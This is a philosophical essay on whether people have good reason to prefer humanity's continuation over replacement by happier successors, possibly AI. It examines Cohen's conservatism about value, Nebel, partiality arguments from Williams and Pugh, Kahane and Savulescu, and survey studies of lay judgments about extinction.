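The subjectivist could instead say that the preference for what exists now is arbitrary. Derek Parfit imagined someone who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. This looks irrational, and she might explain this by saying that "on a Tuesday" does not mark a natural division in the world. But "existing now" is no stranger a category than "mine", since both depend on who is speaking and when, and nobody thinks it irrational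 to care whether a pain is one's own. A preference can also seem arbitrary when it does use a natural category. Nebel's Negative Nancy wants above all to count negatively charged particles, and her ambition seems arbitrary even though negative charge is as natural a property as any.

Perhaps a preference for the status quo is arbitrary when the status quo itself came about for no good reason. Nebel tests this with a case he calls Traffic Genie, in which a genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. Road signs would reverse by magic, drivers would wake up remembering that they had always driven on the right, and there would be no extra accidents. Many people would say that Parliament should not prefer the left merely because it is the status quo. The subjectivist can say that the original choice of side was as arbitrary as a coin toss. But suppose left-handed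 legislators had chosen the left out of a superstition that nobody now holds. They would have had a motive, yet Parliament would have no better reason to keep to the left today. Nothing about driving on the left makes it worth keeping for its own sake. A subjectivist can't criticize the preference on that ground, because she denies that there are reasons of this sort.

The argument seems sound, but it matters less to the dispute over successors than to economics. Shiller, Bostrom and Ord compare how good outcomes are, and they can accept that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone actually wants. If subjectivists can't fault people for favouring humanity because it already exists, they also can't fault people for favouring successors because they are new.

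### Job's second family

An objective theory holds that reasons for preferring an outcome come from its features. Nebel agrees that being the status quo is not one of the features that provide such reasons. But he argues that if Cohen's principle is true, people who favour the status quo are sometimes responding to a deeper reason, namely that a valuable thing exists and the alternative would destroy it. They would not have this reason if the thing were not part of the status quo. Premise (4) of the debunking argument could then be true, but premise (5), that nobody has any other adequate reason to prefer humanity, would be false.

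The principle gives no reason to keep driving on the left, which has no value of its own. It does seem to explain why Job, in the Bible, has reason to treat his children as irreplaceable but not his sheep. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and at the end gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as he had. Nebel thinks that Job should still regret what happened, because new children do not make up for dead ones. Doubling his livestock, by contrast, looks like fair compensation.

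Other features of Job's story could produce the same judgment. The children died early and violently, and they were his. Nebel acknowledges that examples of love are closer to personal value, and uses them as an analogy for how people should value things in general. In a version closer to the replacement case, Job's children would live long, happy lives without having children, and a happier family would then take over the farm. This version lacks the horror of the original, though something may still be lost, perhaps a family line and its ways of doing things. Anyone who uses Job's story to defend preserving humanity needs to rely only on that possible loss.

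Nebel shows how the principle helps people who fail the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life or a culture's understanding of itself. She need not believe that the present level is ideal. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the gains from greater intelligence may still outweigh this damage.

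Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to him, since Bostrom and Ord limit it to judgments about how good consequences are, and he was making a claim about how to treat valuable things. Nebel replies that the two kinds of judgment are connected. In a case he calls Lifebuoy, someone can save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from her mother, who would then drown. One death is less bad than two, but Nebel thinks the world in which she lets her mother keep the lifebuoy may still be better all things considered, because she acts rightly in it. Similarly, a world in which people preserve valuable things may be better because they do what they have reason to do. Ralf Bader reviewed *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing Cohen's essay, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. According to Nebel, Bader has a simpler answer, which is that Cohen's view is best understood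 as a theory of what is valuable in the first place.

On Nebel's account, the extra value comes from people acting to preserve humanity, so a future in which humanity survives by luck would lack it. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is good in itself, whether or not anyone brings it about, needs something more like Bader's reading.

Nebel claims only that some status quo bias is fully rational if Cohen's principle is true. He offers no new argument for the principle and does not defend it against objections. He also warns that people who accept it may give it too much weight, or use it to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway.

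### A premium on what exists

Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight his reason should carry when it conflicts with other truths. The implications are easier to see with an invented figure, so suppose that people add 10 per cent to the value of whichever population already exists.

| Already there | Proposed replacement | Comparison | Result |
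|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, worth 100 | Successors, worth 105 | 110 against 105 | Keep humanity |
| Successors, worth 105 | Humanity, worth 100 | 115.5 against 100 | Keep the successors |
| Humanity, worth 100 | Successors, worth 130 | 110 against 130 | Bring in the successors |

It may seem inconsistent to prefer humanity to these successors when humanity exists, but the successors to humanity when they exist instead. Nebel replies that nobody holds both preferences at the same time. A person who follows the rule also can't be led through a series of exchanges that leaves her back where she began but poorer, because she makes an exchange only if it raises value by more than 10 per cent.

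In the replacement case, the successors are happier than human beings have ever been, so the relevant figure is 130. A modest premium on existing value would not be enough to favor keeping humanity over them. A conservative who wants to refuse the replacement needs a much larger premium, and it is hard to say what would justify it. Parents would not exchange their child for another who was ten times as happy, yet few people mourn for long when a good restaurant is replaced by one twice as good. Cohen gives no rule for deciding which of these cases humanity resembles.

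A different difficulty arises when improvements come in a series. Suppose that each population can create only the next one, which is 5 per cent better. Humanity, at 100, refuses to make way for successors at 105. If those successors existed, they would refuse to make way for theirs at 110.25, and so on. Ten steps would raise the value to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Someone with the 10 per cent premium would accept a single change from 100 to 163, but she refuses each 5 per cent step and so loses the whole gain of 63 per cent.

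Whether this counts against Cohen depends on whether each step replaces one population with another. If it does, ten valuable populations disappear, whereas the single change ends only one. If each loss counts as 10 per cent of the value of the population that disappears, the ten losses add up to about 126, twice the gain of 63, while the loss from the single change is 10. A conservative who cares about each population for its own sake can therefore defend treating the two routes differently.

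Refusing makes no sense if each step only improves the existing population. Cohen wants to keep valuable things, not the exact condition they are in, and a college that installs plumbing is still the same college. A rule that adds 10 per cent to the value of the present condition therefore favours the wrong thing. A flat percentage also gives new populations too much protection. It protects one created yesterday as much as one with a long history, which is hard to reconcile with how little people mind losing the newly carved *Eve*. Both faults are in the measure, so a conservative can drop it and keep the principle.

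The principle also offers an answer to the puzzle of the ten kinds of being, which can't all be right if each claims to be the best. If each claims only that it exists and is worth keeping, all ten can be right that this is a reason against the next replacement. But each must then admit that its predecessors had the same reason to resist being replaced by it.

Nebel suggests another reason for comparing every option with the status quo. The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that "better than" is always transitive. A long life with two years of excruciating torture seems better than one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture milder again. Enough of these steps lead to a life with one extra mosquito bite a month, which is surely better than the life with two years of torture. If Temkin is right, it may be impossible to rank all the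 options consistently, and people might have to choose by comparing each option with their starting point. Someone could then approve of every implant in a series of 40 and still reject the final stage. Nebel says only that the idea is worth considering, and few people would give up transitivity just to justify keeping humanity.

### What exactly people would be keeping

Cohen's principle covers valuable things that already exist, but the replacement case puts in question the lives of people who do not yet exist. Pugh and colleagues raise this difficulty in discussing enhancement. They say that particular human beings exist, not "some abstract notion of 'humanity'", so it is unclear how the principle could extend to later generations. Whether it can depends on what the valuable thing is.

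| What people might preserve | Would it end if humanity faded? | Could successors keep it going? |
|---|---|---|
| The human beings now alive | They would live out their lives | No, but nobody cuts their lives short |
| The human species | Yes | No |
| Human culture | Only if nobody carried it on | In large part |

If only living individuals count, the principle gives us a reason not to kill them but little reason to object if fewer and fewer people are born, because everyone who exists still gets a full life.

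Cohen gives the example of All Souls, his Oxford college, which he wanted to remain what it is even if changing it into something else would produce better research. The college exists now, although some of its future fellows have not been born, and people keep it going by electing new fellows. Humanity might likewise count as an existing thing that people preserve by having children.

The comparison answers the worry about future people, but a species may not be valuable in the way a college is. All Souls has purposes, customs and a character that its members can describe and love, whereas a species is a line of descent. The people in that line are valuable, and so are their friendships and their music, but it is harder to say what further value the line itself has. Someone who sees none will think that humanity's fading out involves natural deaths and no additional loss. The conservative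 has one advantage over other defenders of human nature, because she need not claim that evolution produced something specially good. As Pugh and colleagues point out, if humans had evolved differently, that other nature would now deserve preserving.

Languages, games, institutions and traditions of argument clearly exist and have value. Artificial beings could also speak the languages and run the institutions. Some practices, such as nursing a baby, seem to depend on human bodies, though many others don't. A conservative about culture therefore has reason to want successors who would carry on human culture and to resist successors who would start afresh, but much less reason to oppose successors altogether.

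Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism, and argues that the object-affecting version can solve problems that the other two face. The name "object-affecting" suggests a parallel with the person-affecting view. If destroying a valuable object is bad for that object, but failing to create one is not bad for any object, that would explain why preserving valuable things should take priority over creating them. Applying this argument to humanity requires identifying an object for which humanity's end would be bad.

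Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to valuable things that form part of their lives, and that the pain of breaking an attachment is a reason to favour things that somebody is attached to. This supports the last human generations' wish to continue their line, but it gives no reason to think the world worse once they have died. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead derives the reason to conserve a thing from certain properties of that thing, and so does not appeal to status quo bias. A defender of humanity who took this approach would have to name the properties, and successors who had them would deserve conserving too once they existed.

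### Existing evils

The principle covers only valuable things, so it gives no reason to preserve war or cancer. It is harder to apply to things that are partly good and partly bad. Cohen asks whether he would want genetic manipulation to eliminate envy, and answers that he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features. He suspects this is partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures people cherish. Cruelty is a harder case than envy. It has been part of the same package throughout recorded history, but few people would say it is part of why they cherish humans.

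According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen holds that justice always overrides the conservative bias. Nebel says more cautiously that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving valuable things, and that doing the right thing may leave people with something to regret. He mentions the slavery and pyramids of ancient Egypt, which Cohen also discusses.

Ending a population does not treat its members justly, so this ranking does not support replacing humanity merely because a human future will contain injustice and the successors would treat one another better. People owe it to one another to reform their institutions, and they don't fulfill that duty by eliminating everyone who could be wronged. This argument is weaker for nonhuman victims such as farm animals, which might gain a great deal if kinder beings took over.

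Another worry is that people can get used to anything. Amartya Sen describes the "dominated housewife" who comes to accept and even prefer her position. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that preferences like hers are poor evidence of what is good for a person, because they merely follow what she is likely to get. If he is right, a preference for humanity that merely follows what exists might be no better as evidence. Nebel agrees about the housewife but thinks the problem is the domination, which she has good reason not to want even if she is used to it. He also thinks Dorsey's principle is too strong. Under that principle, whether one thing is better for someone than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen, and this would rule out even transition costs as a reason to leave things as they are. Nebel's reply works when people can already tell which parts of the status quo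 are bad. It is less useful for a trait such as ambition, which some people consider one of humanity's strengths and others consider a fault.

### Enhancement that conserves

If conservatives had to keep humanity exactly as it is, they would have to oppose most enhancement as well as replacement. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu find no such sweeping objection to enhancement in Cohen's view, partly because other values can outweigh the reason to conserve what exists. Cohen believed that justice requires people to correct for bad luck, and having less talent than others is bad luck, so his egalitarianism may support some genetic enhancement.

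Some enhancements also preserve what is already valuable. In one of their examples, Edward watches his father die at 72 with much left undone, then takes drugs that stop his own ageing and give him 30 more years. Normal ageing would have destroyed his hearing, strength and memory, so he keeps these valuable things by changing himself. In another, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage, giving up a feature of his character to save something he values far more.

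Pugh and colleagues also defend improvements that go beyond preservation. All Souls has acquired electricity and new buildings over the centuries without ceasing to be what it is, but a glass tower in its main quad would spoil it. They think human nature can change in the same organic way, and mention the steady rise in IQ scores over recent generations and the long decline in violence, which hardly anyone regrets. They grant that Cohen's arguments may limit how people should enhance themselves, and that even a justified change may give reason for some regret.

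This view leaves room for gradual transformation, at least if it respects what is already there, but gives less guidance about when to stop. A college can add one fitting building after another until the old ones are a small part of it, and people may disagree about whether it is still the same place. Someone who accepts a slow series of implants because each fits well with what came before has the same problem deciding when to stop.

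In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, John Danaher argues that conservatives should actively promote enhancement. He assumes that Cohen's principle is correct and argues that automation is the greatest threat to existing values. Machines may take away work that gives people mastery and status, make government decisions that citizens can't understand, and do so much for people that they achieve little themselves. A hospital that buys robotic surgeons may get better results, but a surgeon who has spent her life acquiring her skills loses much of what gave that life meaning. Danaher suggests that the hospital could instead give human surgeons drugs or implants that steady their hands and improve their concentration. People with better memories and reasoning might also be able to follow and challenge decisions that algorithms help to make.

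The obvious alternative is to resist both automation and enhancement. Danaher accepts that a conservative would probably prefer this, but doubts that it is feasible, because the technologies are already part of everyday life and powerful interests favour them. He also considers the objection that automation is advancing much faster than biomedicine, and replies that a greater threat makes enhancement more urgent. This reply isn't convincing, because enhancement that arrives too late conserves nothing. If automation is well ahead, it may be better to spend the effort on limiting it, however difficult that is. His argument does show that a conservative may have to choose which valuable things to keep, since people might have to alter themselves to go on doing the work they do now.

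Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, looks at what people might lose through radical enhancement. He starts from Nicholas Agar's warning that it could make people stop caring about things that matter to them. Agar compares this to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people" who have no emotions and don't miss them. Agar thinks being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but that it would still be a mistake for a human to become one.

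Agar explains this by values that belong to the human species, but Davies thinks the argument is stronger without them. A young radical may dread turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father because she wants to keep her own values, although there is nothing inhuman about capitalism. Similarly, if a woman's intelligence increased enormously, she might lose interest in what she and her husband enjoy together. She has reason now to avoid that, even if she would later be happier with someone else.

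Davies treats this as a reason to hesitate, not as a general case against radical enhancement. Two people who love Bach might both move on to music that nobody can now imagine and still share a love of music. Couples in which one partner has dementia often keep a relationship that both value, even as the gap between their abilities grows. Someone who is deeply troubled by her emotions might not lose much by becoming a pod person. Davies also doubts that the worry applies to much longer lives. If people's reasons to resist radical change come from their own values and relationships, as he suggests, those reasons vary from person to person and concern people who already have something to lose. They have little bearing on whether the beings born in a thousand years should be human.

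## Partiality for humanity

One of Cohen's reasons for preserving human beings is that "they are us". This is a reason of partiality, which a person has only because of her own connection to what she favours. A father can spend his evenings coaching his daughter without thinking she is the most talented child in the school. Similarly, someone might prefer humanity to its successors because it is her own kind, while granting that the successors would be happier, kinder and more creative.

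Partiality and conservatism about value recommend the same thing only while the judge belongs to the population that already exists.

| Already there | Who judges | Conservatism favours | Partiality favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | A human | Humans | Humans |
| Humans | A successor | Humans | Successors |
| Successors | A human | Successors | Humans |
| Successors | A successor | Successors | Successors |

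### Williams and the benevolent aliens

In 1979, the philosopher Robert Adams briefly suggested that people can legitimately prefer that humanity continue rather than be replaced by a more excellent species. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) credit him with anticipating their argument.

Bernard Williams defends a similar idea in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks it is an illusion that anything matters from the point of view of the universe. In his view, human beings matter to human beings, and giving them priority requires no further claim. Critics such as Peter Singer answer that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white".

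Williams replies that partiality for humans works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom cited race alone, but made false claims about intelligence or character, which at least looked like relevant reasons. People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building rush to help without any further reason, and it is hard to see what a further reason would add. Someone who justified insecticides by pointing to human language and technology would have to think it simply better for clever animals to flourish than for insects, which are astonishing in their own way.

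Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already have but rarely need to state, because no other creature on Earth can argue with them.

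In a harsher version, the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them, because by her own standards her reluctance could be another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

Neither version separates loyalty to humanity from other reasons for siding with the resisters. In the harsher version, a reader may side with them because she objects to killing, and in the milder one because she objects to aliens altering people's minds without permission. In a better test, the aliens would wait until humans had freely stopped having children. A reader who still sided with the resisters would more clearly show loyalty to humanity.

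### Savulescu's reply

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against a reply by Julian Savulescu. Savulescu points out that racists could treat race as a basic reason that needs no support, and that most of them offered excuses only by historical accident. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that Williams himself admitted the difference might not clear humans of prejudice. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it does not answer Savulescu's point, because a racist who stopped making excuses would not have a better case.

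Savulescu also considers a version of the burning building case in which the people inside are permanently unconscious. Far fewer of us would think that everyone should rush to save them. He infers that we care about persons, beings with capacities such as autonomy and self-awareness, and not about humans as such. Grau replies that personhood doesn't explain all our behaviour, and cites Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. Both may be right, since respect for a human body and the urge to rescue someone can have different sources. But the successors are persons too, so if personhood explains the urge to rescue, that urge gives no reason to prefer humans to the successors.

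Savulescu says self-interest could justify fighting back if the aliens want to kill humans, though he also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether morality permits resistance. Self-interest would be even less help in the replacement case, where nobody's life is in danger. Singer answers Williams more directly, saying he is on the side that does what is right, even in the unlikely event that this meant removing humanity.

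### Partiality based on a shared history

Savulescu later helped to develop a more careful case for partiality in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016). The paper starts from the ordinary belief that a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers. But he could not justify saving one stranger instead of two by saying that the one was of his own race. Defenders of partiality therefore need to explain why some attachments justify it and others don't.

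Pugh and colleagues apply Thomas Hurka's account of national loyalty to groups whose members mostly never meet. Hurka thinks such loyalty depends on a shared history and on the good that history has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but it is an evil one and gives him no justification for favouring them. A replica of someone's wife might have all her good qualities but would share no past with that person. Fellow citizens who are strangers can still share a good history, for example if they have built a national health service together.

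Pugh and colleagues apply this to the species. Only humans share the part of history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and that history has produced science, art and a great deal of well-being. Pugh and colleagues grant that it has also produced evil, but think the good plausibly outweighs the evil.

Pugh and colleagues use two rescue cases to judge how much partiality for humanity counts. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, she must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is also a person, it seems plausible that she may save the human. They conclude that this partiality is a weak reason, which counts only after people have met the more stringent duties they owe to all persons. Jeff McMahan, who doubts that species membership matters at all, thinks it could at most justify doing "marginally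 more" for humans.

In their other paper, Pugh and colleagues go further and say that people may save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point". A reason that only breaks ties could not justify this. They compare favouring humanity to putting one's family first. But the man at the pier may save his brother instead of two other people, while their rescue cases involve a choice between one life and another. If duties to persons come first, a rescuer should presumably save two extraterrestrials rather than one human. Their cases therefore don't show that loyalty to humanity is as strong as loyalty to a brother.

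Defenders of partiality have a better argument against replacement. Not creating someone harms nobody, so partiality need not outweigh anyone's claims. It can then give people a reason to refuse to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if replacement would be clearly better from an impartial standpoint. Shiller would not accept this, because his Future Beneficence Principle also covers choices about who will exist. The argument also fails once successors exist, because they then have claims as persons. On this account, partiality is weakest in that case, which is where it differs from conservatism.

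Pugh and colleagues also argue that partiality, like Cohen's principle, gives no reason to reject longer lives. They think it would not outweigh the case for moral enhancement if such enhancement were needed to stop a small group from destroying everyone. In their view, it permits even radical change if each stage is continuous with the one before, so it mainly supports resisting sudden transformations.

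### Why people now living might care

A person can also have a stake in humanity's future because the value of her own life's activities depends on it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living out their natural lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In another scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose confidence in the value of what they do. Cancer research would seem pointless if a cure were decades away, and so might much art and scholarship. Yet people already know that everyone now alive will die, without losing that confidence. Scheffler infers that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

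This is a conjecture about how people would react to two scenarios in which nobody succeeds humanity. Successors who performed our music and finished our proofs might preserve much of what people would otherwise lose, which is why Danaher can use the same idea to defend creating artificial offspring. The last generations might still feel differently about successors who heard their music in a wholly alien way. Like other reasons that depend on the feelings of living people, this one no longer applies once those people die. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that Scheffler doubts his theory of partiality extends to humanity as a whole.

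### Panickssery's comparison with family

Without appealing to history, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery says in her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist* that she prefers her own kind and that biology has hardwired this preference into her. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to philosophies on which she should welcome the same thing for humanity. She thinks trying to build a worthy successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

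Sterilising or killing relatives would be wrong no matter who replaced them, so her example shows less than it seems to. A fairer comparison would be the gentler version of Job's story, in which the family has no more children. She could still be very sorry to see her family end that way, even though nobody would have wronged it.

A commenter on the post replies that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another answers that aggression sabotages people's other goals, whereas they can prefer their own kind without giving up those goals. A third points out that this isn't always true, since someone who also cares about happiness in all its forms must give up some of it if a world full of humans leaves no room for conscious AIs. One proposal is to reserve everything within a billion light years for ordinary human life and leave the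 rest of the universe to people with more cosmic ambitions, but a dispute over the Earth would be harder to settle.

### Whether the argument also licenses racism

Hurka's conditions exclude loyalty to a race as such, because sharing a skin colour is not a relationship. But many ethnic groups share a history that has produced music, literature and mutual aid, so the conditions seem to permit some ethnic loyalty. Williams notes that many people approve of such loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones.

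Whether a loyalty is acceptable depends partly on how people treat outsiders because of it. A woman may give money to preserve her grandparents' language, but she may not refuse someone a job for not speaking it, or let two people drown to save one who does. By this standard, someone who would rather have human children than build successors does no wrong, because she takes nothing from anyone. Someone who would destroy existing conscious machines to make room for more humans is much closer to a racist. Defenders of partiality for humanity can thus avoid justifying racism, but only if they accept the same limits on how humans may treat machines.

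John Cottingham suggests judging a kind of partiality by a different test, whether it belongs in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Racism fails this test because societies do better without it. Pugh and colleagues object that the test would permit racism wherever it happened to help people flourish. The test is also poorly suited to a dispute over succession, because its only standard is what is good for humans.

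### Whether successors could be ours

Sharing a species, like sharing a skin colour, is not a relationship, so Pugh and colleagues base partiality for humanity on shared history. This is awkward in a case where the successors have always lived on Earth and humans would be newly created. Those humans would have no part in human history, so a human judge would have little reason to favour them. She would have to appeal to shared biology, which is the hardest basis for partiality to defend.

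No living person took part in the evolution of language, but a child born tomorrow will inherit that history from the people who raise her. Artificial successors who learned from human writing and carried on human mathematics might inherit it too, just as an adopted child becomes part of a family without sharing its genes. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and suggests that we would not much mind. Grau replies that this shows only that the scientific concept of a species has little moral importance, because the everyday concept of a human being would include our silicon neighbours. His reply defends Williams, but it also implies that some artificial successors could count as human in the morally important sense.

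Panickssery instead objects to a break in the line of descent. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation produces and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat and the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas are not the chimpanzees' descendants. She might even accept descendants who came out of a perfectly accurate simulation of her family, provided every person along the way lived an equally real life, so her objection is not to silicon itself.

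Adoption shows that families can survive a break in biological descent, but parents adopt a child to love her, while companies mostly build AI systems to do work. Whether AI successors became humanity's children might depend on how they and humans had lived together, which the replacement case does not specify.

Kinship may also come in degrees. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and its successors' future is worth 130, and a human judge multiplies the value of a future by 1.5 if it belongs to her own kind. She prefers humanity, at 150, to successors who are strangers, at 130. If the successors grew up in human culture and she feels half as close to them as to humans, she multiplies their future by 1.25, which brings it to 162.5, and she prefers them. A judge who is partial to her own kind can therefore favour replacement if she feels close enough to the successors.

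### A permission or a judgment

In the comments on her post, Panickssery says it would be odd to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. She hopes they will agree that everyone may favour their own family, and she hopes they also want humanity to exist. Successors could make the same argument for favouring their own kind. If partiality is permitted, humans and successors can each prefer their own kind to the other, and neither need be mistaken.

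Permission to favour humanity does not answer the charge of bias, because the debunking argument is about the judgment that humanity's continuation is better. Suppose a mother is judging a music competition that her son has entered. She may cheer for him and pay for his lessons. But if she gives him the highest mark and someone accuses her of bias, she can't reply that mothers may favour their sons. She has to point to something in his playing. Likewise, someone who says the human future is better needs a reason for that claim other than her right to side with humanity.

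If she withdraws the claim but still sides with humanity, the debunking argument has no judgment to discredit. The evolutionary origin of her preference also matters less, because a preference does not have to track the truth as a judgment does.

Williams would reject the comparison with a competition because he thinks nobody can judge from a standpoint outside human life. If he is right, Shiller can't appeal to such a standpoint to say that the successors' future is better. But the successors still do better by ordinary human standards such as kindness. Humans also value loyalty, but that explains why they should side with humanity, not why humanity's future is better.

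Some philosophers say that an outcome can be better relative to one person and worse relative to another. On this view, the human future might be better relative to humans, and the successors' future better relative to successors. This is a judgment about which future is better, not merely a permission to favor one. But the successors' future could still be better impartially, so the view does not support someone who denies that it is.

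To defend the impartial judgment, she would have to show that loyalty makes the human future itself better. Nebel suggests that a world may be better because people act rightly in it, which offers one way to do this. But if people are merely permitted to side with humanity, they act just as rightly when they step aside, so neither future gains any value. Humanity's survival would gain value this way only if people ought to side with it. Pugh and colleagues mention that, on some views, a rescuer must save the human person and not the extraterrestrial, but they defend only the claim that the rescuer may do so.

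## What studies show about judgments of extinction and succession

The debunking argument starts from the claim that people think it better for humanity to continue than to be replaced. No published study appears to have tested this by asking people to compare a human future with a better one belonging to AI successors. Psychologists have come closest by asking how bad extinction would be and what makes a population good. Philosophers have also asked people whether they would leave a pleasant simulation, which at least reverses the status quo by making the simulation the life they already have.

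### How bad people think extinction is

Derek Parfit expected most people to reject his view that going from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

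With eight billion people alive, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Anyone who says the second is greater must think extinction causes a further loss that outweighs the 4.8 billion extra deaths in the first. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The table shows the percentage who gave it in each version of the question.

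| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no further detail | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

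The first two samples are large, with 1,251 and 855 people. The student sample had 196. The researchers recruited the last group through effective altruism and existential risk networks, and it had only 71 people.

Parfit was right about most people. Unless prompted, they seem to think about the victims rather than the end of the species. They more readily think about the species when the victims are zebras, which suggests that people's concern for a species' survival isn't limited to their own. This doesn't mean they would mourn zebras more than humans, because participants only compared two gaps between outcomes within each scenario.

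In the sterility version nobody dies early, so it resembles the fading of humanity. Twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the first version, but the smaller increase among Americans was not statistically significant.

The very good future had the largest effect. Participants read that, unless everyone died, people would eventually live without war, crime or depression. Most then found extinction uniquely bad, so they clearly care how good the lost future would have been. We don't know whether that future has to be human, because nobody in the story replaces humanity. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which everyone dies and successors enjoy the same future. If the share who found extinction uniquely bad fell back towards 20 per cent, participants would mostly have been valuing the good lives. If it stayed near 70 per cent,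 they would have been valuing something that successors can't supply.

When the researchers described extinction, they also said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Successors might preserve much of both, so the new version would have to specify whether they did.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad.

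The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. A peaceful replacement would remove the pain, and successors who continued human science might prevent much of the loss of progress. The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, since Shiller would say that the successors are the future generations.

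Coleman and colleagues also show that the form of a question strongly affects the answers. They asked one American sample about extinction by itself, and 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Someone who says that the end of humanity would be terrible might therefore still choose the successors when asked to compare the two futures.

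### What makes a population good

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 people on how they judge the value of populations with different numbers of happy and unhappy people. In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world where everyone was either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants who considered a population of 1,000 said on average that 76 per cent would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it did not.

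Perhaps they thought that torture was more intense than falling in love. In the next experiment, 356 people used a scale from −100 to 100, which made it easier to match equal amounts of happiness and unhappiness. They still wanted 72 per cent of people to be happy when both states were extreme, and 65 per cent when both were mild. At 72 per cent, one extremely unhappy person offsets about 2.6 extremely happy ones (72 ÷ 28).

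This weighting would favor successors who suffered less than humans. Suppose that 80 of every 100 humans were extremely happy and 20 extremely unhappy, while for successors the numbers were 95 and 5. If happiness and suffering counted equally, the human population would score 60 and the successors 90. If suffering counted 2.6 times as much as happiness, humans would score 28 and successors 82.

In other experiments, participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Most therefore don't seem to share the view, common in person-affecting ethics, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Participants also preferred populations with more total well-being and populations with a higher average. They preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, but their preference for the better total grew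 stronger when they were asked to reflect.

The successors in the replacement case do better on both measures, so participants who applied these judgments to that case would say that the successors' future was better. Someone who still prefers humanity must then be relying on something besides well-being, or must not believe that the successors have any. But the participants were thinking about people, and their intuitions may not carry over to happy machines. Caviola and colleagues also acknowledge that most of us probably value other things too, such as knowledge and beauty.

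### Polls about AI

Recent polls measure fear of AI, or views about its status, more often than acceptance of a successor to humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. People can fear that AI will destroy humanity without considering whether the machines would live well afterwards.

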